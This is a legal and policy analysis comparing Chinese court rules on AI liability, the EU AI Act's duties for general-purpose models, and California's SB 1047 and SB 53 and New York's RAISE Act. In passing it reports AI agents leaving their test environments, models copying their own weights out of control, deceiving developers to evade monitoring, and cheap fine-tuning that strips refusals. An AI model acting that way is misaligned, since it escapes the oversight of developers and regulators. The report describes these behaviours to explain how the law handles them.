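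This is hard to reconcile with the Interim Measures. The regulator treats the provider as the author of the content, while the civil courts will now treat it, for many purposes, like a platform that carries other people's content. Both comparisons are imperfect, but the second may leave some victims without compensation. Someone defamed in a post can sue the person who wrote it, but there may be no such person when a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime without being prompted to. A victim harmed before anyone has sent a notice may then get nothing.

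There is an exception, but its scope is unclear. Under Article 1197 of the Civil Code, a platform that knew or should have known of a user's infringement and did nothing is liable together with the user, even if no one notified it. Lawyers call this the "red flag" rule. The opinions have no separate article on it, but People's Court Daily reports that the court's judicial committee does not rule out applying it to AI companies that ignore obvious infringement. The committee took the position that companies cannot profit without also accepting responsibility.

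Stopping an output is also harder than deleting a post, because a model can produce the same falsehood again in other words. A provider that rents its model, as the Guangzhou website did, cannot correct the model. Article 7 does not require the provider to pass the notice on to the developer, so the developer may never hear of the problem.

### Training records and open-source developers

A separate article covers copyright and gives judges more discretion. They are to weigh the type of service, the source of the training data, each party's role in producing the content, the precautions taken and the profits. China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) reports that Li Jian, head of the court's intellectual property division, said at the press conference that liability should match control and duty of care. The Guangzhou and Hangzhou rulings would both be consistent with these factors.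 The court left open whether training on copyrighted works without permission is lawful, because the drafters could not agree.

The rules on evidence may matter more to developers. A rights holder must show that the AI generated the content and that it is substantially similar to the protected work. If the developer denies infringement, the court should order it to produce the sources of its training data, records of the training process and an explanation of how the model works. 安 (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, quotes Xiao Youdan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who considers this the most significant step in the copyright rules. A developer that kept poor records will find it hard to defend itself. If a party refuses without good reason to hand over documents it holds, 程 adds, the court can accept the other side's claim that the documents would have hurt that party's case.

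These rules work best when the developer is the defendant. The Guangzhou website could not have produced training records because only its supplier had them, and a judge could hardly hold that against the website. Rights holders now have a reason to sue the developer too, if they can identify it.

Under the 2026 opinions, courts should grant open-source developers an "appropriate" exemption from liability after considering the licence, its restrictions, the safety measures and how much the developer disclosed. If a developer supplies some of the code modules needed to develop AI software free of charge, and has publicly explained their functions and safety risks, the court may find it not liable when others use them to infringe.

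It is unclear how far this covers open-weight models. The sentence refers to "some code modules", while a published model is a complete set of weights, usually with a little code to run it. The opinions mention open and closed models elsewhere, so the narrower wording could be deliberate, but it could also be loose drafting. The article is among those on intellectual property, so it is also unclear whether it applies to other kinds of harm.

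You Yunting, a lawyer writing in 虎嗅网's *最高法发布人工智能纠纷案件意见 开源AI软件责任豁免需满足功能与风险披露要求* (2026), assumes that models are covered and doubts that Chinese developers meet the condition. He found that the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B all disclaim liability, but none explains what the model is for or what could go wrong with it. He expects companies to rewrite the licences, but they may not need to, because the rule requires a public explanation without specifying where, and a technical report published with the weights might be enough.

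安 also reports the drafters' argument, from their own commentary, that the law should require less care of free software developers because they earn nothing from the licence and generally have little control over what others do with the code. Their argument accurately describes what happens after release. But the developer of an open-weight model could have tested it and held it back before then, and some developers release models free to sell other services. The disclosure condition also has a weakness, because a developer could find that its model is good at breaking into computer systems, say so publicly, release the weights anyway and ask for the exemption. A judge could refuse because safety measures are among the factors, but only after someone had been harmed.

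### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

Economists and lawyers have an older way of choosing whom to hold liable. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, while also counting the expense of running the legal system. Liability should therefore usually fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party will then take precautions when they cost less than the harm, and pay for the harm when they don't.

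This is close to 程's rule about control, but not the same. A developer might be able to prevent a certain harm only by retraining a model at enormous expense, while a small company could prevent it by spending an afternoon on a filter. Both have control, but Calabresi would hold the small company liable because it can prevent the harm at less expense.

Whether the Guangzhou ruling passes this test depends on how many services use the model. A filter for one character costs each service little, but the total grows with the number of services. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter costs each service 5,000 yuan and that the developer could remove Ultraman from the model for 500,000 yuan. Filtering is far cheaper if only one service uses the model, but 200 services would spend a million yuan on filters between them, which would make the developer the cheaper avoider.

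Holding the services liable might still lead to the cheaper solution if they could bargain with the developer, for example by demanding a contract that makes it pay for infringements. Two hundred small customers may struggle to organise that. If they downloaded the weights for free, their only contract with the developer may be a licence that disclaims all liability.

The Hangzhou ruling fits Calabresi's idea better. The users who trained the LoRAs could have avoided the harm simply by choosing another character, but they were numerous and hard to pursue. The platform could search its own gallery for a famous name, while the developer of the base model would have had to guess what others might add to it later.

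Suppose instead that someone uses a model's instructions to make and release a pathogen that kills tens of thousands of people. Suppose also that the damages would be 1 trillion yuan, the chance of this happening is 1 in 1,000 a year, and the company that the law holds liable is worth 1 billion yuan. The expected harm is 1 billion yuan a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most 1 million yuan a year. If better testing and safeguards cost 50 million yuan a year and halved the risk, they would save society 500 million yuan a year and the company only 500,000. A company that considered only its legal liability would not buy them.

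Economists call such a defendant *judgment-proof*. A larger defendant has more to lose, which is one argument for holding a big developer liable rather than a start-up that rents its model. But no company could pay for the worst cases, and money does not compensate the dead. The Chinese law article *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* proposes no-fault liability for high-risk AI, and argues against making developers the first party to answer for harm in use. No-fault liability would leave victims with less to prove, but they still couldn't collect more than the defendant had. Liability that begins only after notice would not help here, because the outbreak itself would be the first notice.

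Calabresi expected a legal system to use both liability, which gives people an incentive to avoid accidents by making them pay, and collective decisions to restrict or forbid certain activities. For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, such a decision would mean a duty to test before release and the power to stop a release that looks too dangerous. Only the developer can run those tests with full access to the model while it can still withhold the weights. The opinions impose no such duty, and courts are badly placed to supervise one because they decide disputes after the event. Courts could still give a developer some reason to test, since a judge applying Article 3 would consider what the developer did to prevent the harm and what was technically possible at the time.

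## The EU AI Act's duties on those who make general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for dangers such as help with chemical weapons, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission. A Chinese court, by contrast, can hold a failure to test against a developer only after someone has suffered harm. The EU Act places other duties on firms that build products on a model and on organisations that use those products.

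### Who has which duties

The Act distinguishes the provider of a *model*, the provider of a *system* built on it (such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants), and the deployer that uses the system. A developer that offers its own model as a chatbot has the duties of both kinds of provider.

| Role | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
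| Developer of a model with "systemic risk" | The same, plus notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Provider of a chatbot or image generator | Tell people they are dealing with AI; mark output so that machines can detect it | August 2026; December 2026 for marking by systems already on the market |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Show that the system meets the Act's safety requirements | December 2027 or August 2028 |
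| Deployer | Disclose deepfakes; use high-risk systems as instructed and under human oversight | August 2026 for deepfakes; December 2027 or August 2028 for high-risk systems |

High-risk uses include some in critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for these uses. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the delay gives time to write technical standards. The Omnibus also bans systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Firms may not market a system for that purpose or without reasonable safeguards against it, and deployers may not use one to make such images. The ban matches responsibility to control quite closely, since the firm answers for its safeguards and the deployer for its own purpose.

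The AI Office supervises model developers, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office also supervises a system if the same company made both it and the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). OpenAI's own chatbot therefore comes under the AI Office, while a start-up's chatbot built on an OpenAI model usually comes under a national authority. Some countries have been slow to prepare, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reports.

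A company can be a model's provider wherever it is based and whether or not it charges for the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list an API, a download and a phone app among the ways to put a model on the EU market. A developer that uploads its weights to someone else's repository is still the provider, so the host doesn't take over its duties. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, is outside the rules however much compute its training took.

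If a developer abroad clearly excludes the EU from the places where others may distribute or use its model, and a firm builds the model into a product for the EU anyway, that firm counts as the model's provider. This ensures that someone within reach of the law is responsible, but the firm may then have to describe training data it has never seen and, for the most powerful models, assess risks without the developer's help.

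### Documents for regulators and for firms that build on the model

The current text of *Article 53*, published by the European Commission, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must give separate documentation to firms that want to build the model into their systems. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

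According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documents for builders cover the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, how to integrate it, and where the training data came from. The developer must supply them without waiting for a request. China's Interim Measures impose no comparable duty. If the Chengdu start-up from the earlier example were in Vienna, it would have a right to a description of the model behind its tenants' chatbot. If the developer's documents were missing or inadequate, the start-up could complain through a channel the AI Office has opened for such firms.

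The builder still learns less than the regulator. Article 53 entitles the AI Office to the results of the developer's evaluations, while the builder gets enough information for "a good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The start-up may learn that the model sometimes invents legal citations, but not how often it did so in the developer's tests. It would have to run its own tests of the model on tenancy law.

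Developers of open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation, because anyone can examine the published model. They must still have a copyright policy and a summary of training content, since the weights reveal little about either. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A licence that bans commercial use, or requires companies with many users to seek a separate licence, doesn't qualify. Developers may still include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

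The EU AI Act's open-source exemption spares developers some paperwork. Unlike the exemption in the Chinese court's 2026 opinions, it does not concern compensation, so whether a developer must pay a victim depends on other laws.

### Extra duties for the most powerful models

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The underlying test is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. A developer whose model passes the threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk if it is just as capable or has an equivalent impact.

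A developer cannot avoid the classification by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. The European Commission considers that such a model still poses risks, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing. This seems right, particularly for open-weight models, because other people can remove the safeguards.

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Because developers plan their compute in advance, the Commission can hear about a powerful model before training starts, whereas China's filing system deals with services that are about to open to the public.

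Article 55 then adds four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including *adversarial testing*, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harmful things;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and other attacks.

The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Most of these are missing from the 31 risks in China's filing tests. Developers must report incidents such as a model copying its own weights out of the company's control.

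The second duty extends furthest along the chain. According to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, it covers risks that may stem from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it. The developer must therefore consider how others will use its model, although it may not know who they are. For an open-weight model, the developer has to do nearly all of this work before release, by predicting how people will use it.

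The duties continue as long as the model is in use, and the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. It is therefore unclear how far the duties cover harm during a developer's internal tests, and the outcome of the Commission's inquiry into AI agents that left their test environments may depend on this question.

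### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 turns them into detailed commitments. A developer that signs the Code can show compliance by following it, and the AI Office will then focus on whether the developer keeps its commitments. A developer that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information, including about changes to its models.

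For risks further along the chain, the Code asks developers of models with systemic risk to keep collecting information after release and to make it easier for modifiers, system providers and users to report serious incidents. This gives developers some knowledge of what they can't see directly. It will probably work best for hosted models, where the developer can check its own logs after a customer reports a problem. With an open-weight model, the developer depends on voluntary reports from people it doesn't know, and those who misuse the model won't send them.

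The Code also covers responsibility within the developer, where one team may know about a danger and another may decide when to release the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who checks that the arrangements work. They must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company that did this properly would find it harder to claim later that no specific person was responsible.

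### What the AI Office can demand

Developers had a year to adapt before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Acting through the AI Office, the Commission can now:

- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model itself, with access to it where necessary;
- require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or recall a model;
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

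The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, it would be €600 million. China's Interim Measures set no fine of their own, although officials can suspend a service.

A recall works best for a hosted model. With an open-weight model, the Commission's powers will not do much good unless the Commission finds a serious problem before release.

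The AI Office may not have enough experts to do that often. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office and can alert it to models that may pose systemic risk.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Some developers received none because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to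 Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that left their test environments. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month or in January.

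According to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, draft procedural rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine in such cases. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

### How a firm further along becomes the provider

A general-purpose chatbot can help plan a dinner menu or decide who gets a job interview. Its maker may have prepared only for uses like menu planning. Article 25 therefore moves responsibility to whoever turns the chatbot into a high-risk system.

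The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, gives three ways an importer, distributor, deployer or other firm can become the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its own name on one already on the market, substantially modify one that remains high-risk afterwards, or change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system.

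Suppose a retailer in Lyon that uses a general chatbot to draft emails starts using it to score job applicants. If the scores are the main basis for deciding whom to interview, this is a high-risk use under draft guidance that Mayer Brown describes. Once the high-risk rules apply, the retailer will go from being just a deployer to having the provider's duties for a system it didn't build. The company that made the model will keep its own duties under Articles 53 and 55.

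Making the retailer responsible is reasonable because it knows what it wants the scores for and can stop using them at any time. But it knows little about how the chatbot works, so Article 25 requires the original provider to cooperate. Since the July 2026 amendment, this has explicitly included providing adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing where relevant.

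The original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that others may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Chatbot companies have a second reason to exclude high-risk uses, because the draft guidance would treat a system as high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as broadly useful without excluding them. If the retailer ignores the exclusion, it could have all of a provider's duties and only public information to help it meet them. That might persuade it to buy a proper recruitment tool instead, which would be a good result, but only if it knows the rule.

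A firm that sets out to build a high-risk system is better placed, because it must have a written agreement with each supplier of a model or other part, specifying the information, technical access and help it needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The requirement will be hard to apply to a downloaded model, as the developer may never have heard of the firm and has little reason to negotiate with it. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but firms need not use them.

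*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles suggest. A recruitment tool might use one company's model, another's search service and a third's filter, and its provider might replace any of them during the year. The provider would need to update its agreements and tests each time.

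### Modifiers and the one-third rule

Article 25 applies to systems, and the Act doesn't specify when someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose *model* becomes the provider of a new one. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission takes the view that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

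The guidelines include a formula for estimating training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Parameters* are essentially the model's weights, and a *token* is a word or part of a word in the training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter that each token requires. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to calculate how each weight should change takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, usually only those are counted.

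Training a dense model with 333 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 333 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. Someone else would have to train it further with a third of that compute, 10^25 FLOP, before becoming its provider. Dividing by 6 × 333 billion shows that this is about 5 trillion tokens of text.

| Training on the 333-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Compute |
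|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| One-third line | 5 trillion | 10^25 FLOP |
| Line if nobody can establish the original compute | 1.7 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| A fine-tune on 100 million tokens | 100 million | 2 × 10^20 FLOP |

The fine-tune in the last row would need 50,000 times as much compute to reach the one-third line. Another example in the guidelines assumes that an H100, a chip widely used for AI, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that in practice. On those assumptions, the fine-tune would take about 112 chip-hours, and reaching the line would take about 5.6 million. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the fine-tune would cost roughly $340 and reaching the line would cost roughly $17 million.

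The number of parameters cancels out because it is the same in the original training and the modification. For ordinary further training, the test is therefore whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat changes to large and small models alike.

Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. They should then estimate it, for instance from published parameter and token counts. If they can't, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. If a model without systemic risk took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the normal threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 90 times the substitute. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore turn customers who modify its model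 into providers when they otherwise wouldn't be.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, which means evaluating the risks of the modified model, reporting incidents and keeping the model secure. These duties are not limited to the modifier's changes.

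If a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through an API, it may be unclear whether the customer or the developer modified it. The guidelines treat control over the weights as an important factor. This suggests that the developer did, because it still holds the weights and can delete the altered version.

The one-third rule does not appear to have changed since July 2025. Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, but it describes the same 10^23 threshold as the 2025 document, so it probably means that document. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

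### Why the line is so high

The Commission gives several reasons. It wants most firms to be able to adapt models without a regulatory burden. EU product law already takes a similar approach, since a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. A modification that uses a third of the original compute probably involves enough new data to matter for copyright. It could also change the model's systemic risk in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee.

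If developers aren't expected to foresee the effects of very large modifications, they presumably are expected to foresee those of smaller ones. That is a reasonable demand on a well-resourced developer, which can fine-tune its own model in harmful ways before release and observe the results. But it is less reasonable to expect the developer to predict what thousands of modifiers will do over several years with data and methods that don't exist yet.

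The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently cross the threshold of a third of the original model's compute. It calls the threshold high in its FAQ and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking. Williams and colleagues cite a survey that put typical fine-tuning below 1% of the original compute, so most modifiers are far below the threshold.

The main objection is that compute measures how much work a modifier did but is a poor measure of how dangerous the result is. A company could spend 10^25 FLOP teaching a model dozens of languages and become a provider with Article 55 duties. Someone else could remove the model's refusals with a small fine-tune and have no such duties, although that change may help a criminal far more.

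The Commission could answer that one third is only an indication, and that the test includes a significant change in systemic risk. A small fine-tune that removed all safeguards might then make the modifier a provider. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission means to judge significance case by case. But the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, and it would be hard to fine someone who had relied on that.

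The guidelines also don't explain how to treat firms that modify the same model in turn. If one firm adds 20% of the original compute and publishes the weights, and a second firm then adds another 20%, the model has changed a good deal, but neither firm may have crossed the compute threshold.

A modifier below the compute threshold can still have duties if it offers a product. A firm that fine-tunes a model for recruitment and sells the resulting tool will be the provider of a high-risk system, however little compute it used. But someone who uses little compute to remove a model's safeguards and only uploads the new weights does not offer a system, and under the Commission's guidelines is probably not the provider of a model either.

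## The frontier developer laws of California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have kept a model's original developer responsible when others made cheap changes to it, a case the EU's rules handle poorly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires developers of frontier models to publish and report how they deal with the most serious risks. New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

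### SB 1047 and cheap fine-tuning

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing the model or using it internally, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would have been barred from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

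If somebody else then changed the model, responsibility depended on the size of the change. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and spent more than $10 million doing so, became the developer of a new covered model, with a developer's duties. A smaller fine-tune produced a "derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives would not cause critical harm. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties under the bill, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which the bill's supporters wrote.

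A modifier had to pass both the compute and dollar thresholds to become a developer. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for the EU's rule, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $50 million, so the compute threshold would have decided most cases at first. The dollar threshold would have mattered later, as computing got cheaper. A state agency could change the compute thresholds from 2027, but only the legislature could change the dollar amounts, except to adjust them for inflation. An earlier draft had set the threshold at a quarter of the original model's compute, much like the EU's one-third rule. Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* describes an amendment to that draft requiring developers to tell modifiers enough to work out whether they had passed the threshold.

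The final bill contained a drafting error that was almost certainly unintended. Read literally, its definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million, so it would have excluded a model whose refusals were removed with $500 of fine-tuning. Another clause partly closed the gap by requiring the safety protocol to assess the risks of "post-training modifications", which included removing safeguards, however little that cost.

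Developers of open-weight models objected that they would be held responsible for things they could not see or stop. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) lists the shutdown requirement and the new liability among the main criticisms of the bill.

The supporters replied that the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. They also pointed out that ordinary negligence law already requires reasonable care. The bill excluded harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's acts had not materially enabled. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, they added that a developer could open-source any covered model if it ran safety tests and made a reasonable judgement about the risk.

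This answers the objection about shutdown but only part of the objection about liability. If fine-tuning that costs a few hundred dollars can remove a model's safeguards, a careful developer has to consider how dangerous the model is without them. For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, reasonable care might mean never publishing the weights. The bill would therefore have been harder on open-weight developers than on others, which was defensible given how little they can do after publication.

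Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, writing that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes his message.

### Who counts as a frontier developer under SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or has begun training one and intends to use that much. A company can therefore have duties before its model is finished. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

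The compute total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks.) If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by dividing its training into stages. The computing power that a finished model uses to answer questions doesn't count.

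Outsiders can only estimate which developers have trained a model above the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. CSIS reports that the research group Epoch AI knew of three such models in May 2026, Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI, and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the law covers five to eight companies, but also that no existing model reaches the threshold, which Epoch AI's estimates contradict. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, and one of its criteria is whether outsiders can verify who meets them.

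Because of the revenue test, a laboratory that uses its frontier model only internally could escape most of SB 53, including the rules on internal use. At the chip prices above, 10^26 FLOP costs about $170 million, which a well-funded laboratory could pay out of investors' money while selling nothing. Without revenue, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one.

### What SB 53 requires

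| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Report at release | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
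| Risks from internal use | None | Send the state summaries of any assessments, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging contracts | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Maximum penalty | None set | $1 million per violation |

Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A cyberattack in which a hacker closely directs the model may therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave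 precise instructions for such an attack.

In its safety framework, a large developer must explain how it decides which capabilities are dangerous, tests for them, reduces the risk, and protects unreleased weights. It must also explain how it reviews this work before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. As Singer and Phillips-Robins note, the law lets the company set its own standards but then holds it to them. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague, since vague commitments are harder to break. Publication is the main check on vagueness, because competitors and journalists can compare frameworks.

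A developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model, so state officials may learn about a dangerous capability only when the public does. SB 53 gives them no power to delay the release. Publishing weights counts as a release, so an open-weight developer above the compute threshold must report too.

Developers must report most incidents only after they cause harm. They must report the theft of weights or a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury, and a catastrophic risk only if it has actually caused harm. The exception, which requires no harm, is a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins warn that this high bar could leave governments with less information for preventing later harm. Governments should surely know about a theft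 before somebody uses the weights to hurt people.

California's law covers developers' internal use of their models, which China's 2023 Measures leave out entirely. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. The duty falls on the only company that can see the risk, but officials see only a summary of that company's own assessment, and the act gives them no right to test the model or stop its use. A company that assessed little would have little to send, although its framework must cover internal risks, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

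Because of these limits, the employees who work on safety may be the state's best source of information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also give anonymous complainants monthly updates and must normally share complaints with directors every quarter. An engineer with no safety role has only the protections of California's general whistleblower law.

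Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, and only from large developers. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is 3%. Bad publicity or a lawsuit under other laws may worry such a company more than the penalty would.

### Modifiers and hosts

A firm that modifies somebody else's open weights has no duty under SB 53 unless it is a frontier developer itself. The definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 FLOP, so the better reading is that the original developer's compute doesn't count toward the modifier's total. The modifier would have to use that much compute itself, which would cost about $170 million and is more than three times SB 1047's compute threshold for modifiers.

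Suppose one company publishes a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is above 10^26 FLOP, so the resulting model appears to be a frontier model. But because neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer, nobody would have to report on it.

Companies that host a frontier model or build apps on it through an API have no duty either, because they haven't trained it. SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to check customers buying enough compute to train a covered model, but SB 53 dropped that requirement.

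It also dropped the original developer's duty of care for derivatives. A large developer that publishes weights should still consider what people who modify the model are likely to do, because "catastrophic risk" includes risks to which the release would materially contribute. After release, however, the developer may know nothing about an altered copy until it appears in the news. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, anticipated this in the memo she issued when she signed the RAISE Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the memo said that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated party could describe the limits of its knowledge. The amended act doesn't repeat this, but it doesn't prevent a developer from describing those limits.

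### Where New York differs on who is covered

Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines frontier developers and large frontier developers just as SB 53 does. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the revenue test replaced one based on compute. CSIS reports that a previous version also covered some models that took at least $5 million of computing to make by *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more powerful one. Legislators removed this provision too, so a small model can now gain dangerous abilities from a large one and stay outside the act.

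The act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, as well as the Empire AI research consortium. SB 53 has no such exemption, though few universities could afford to train a model with 10^26 FLOP.

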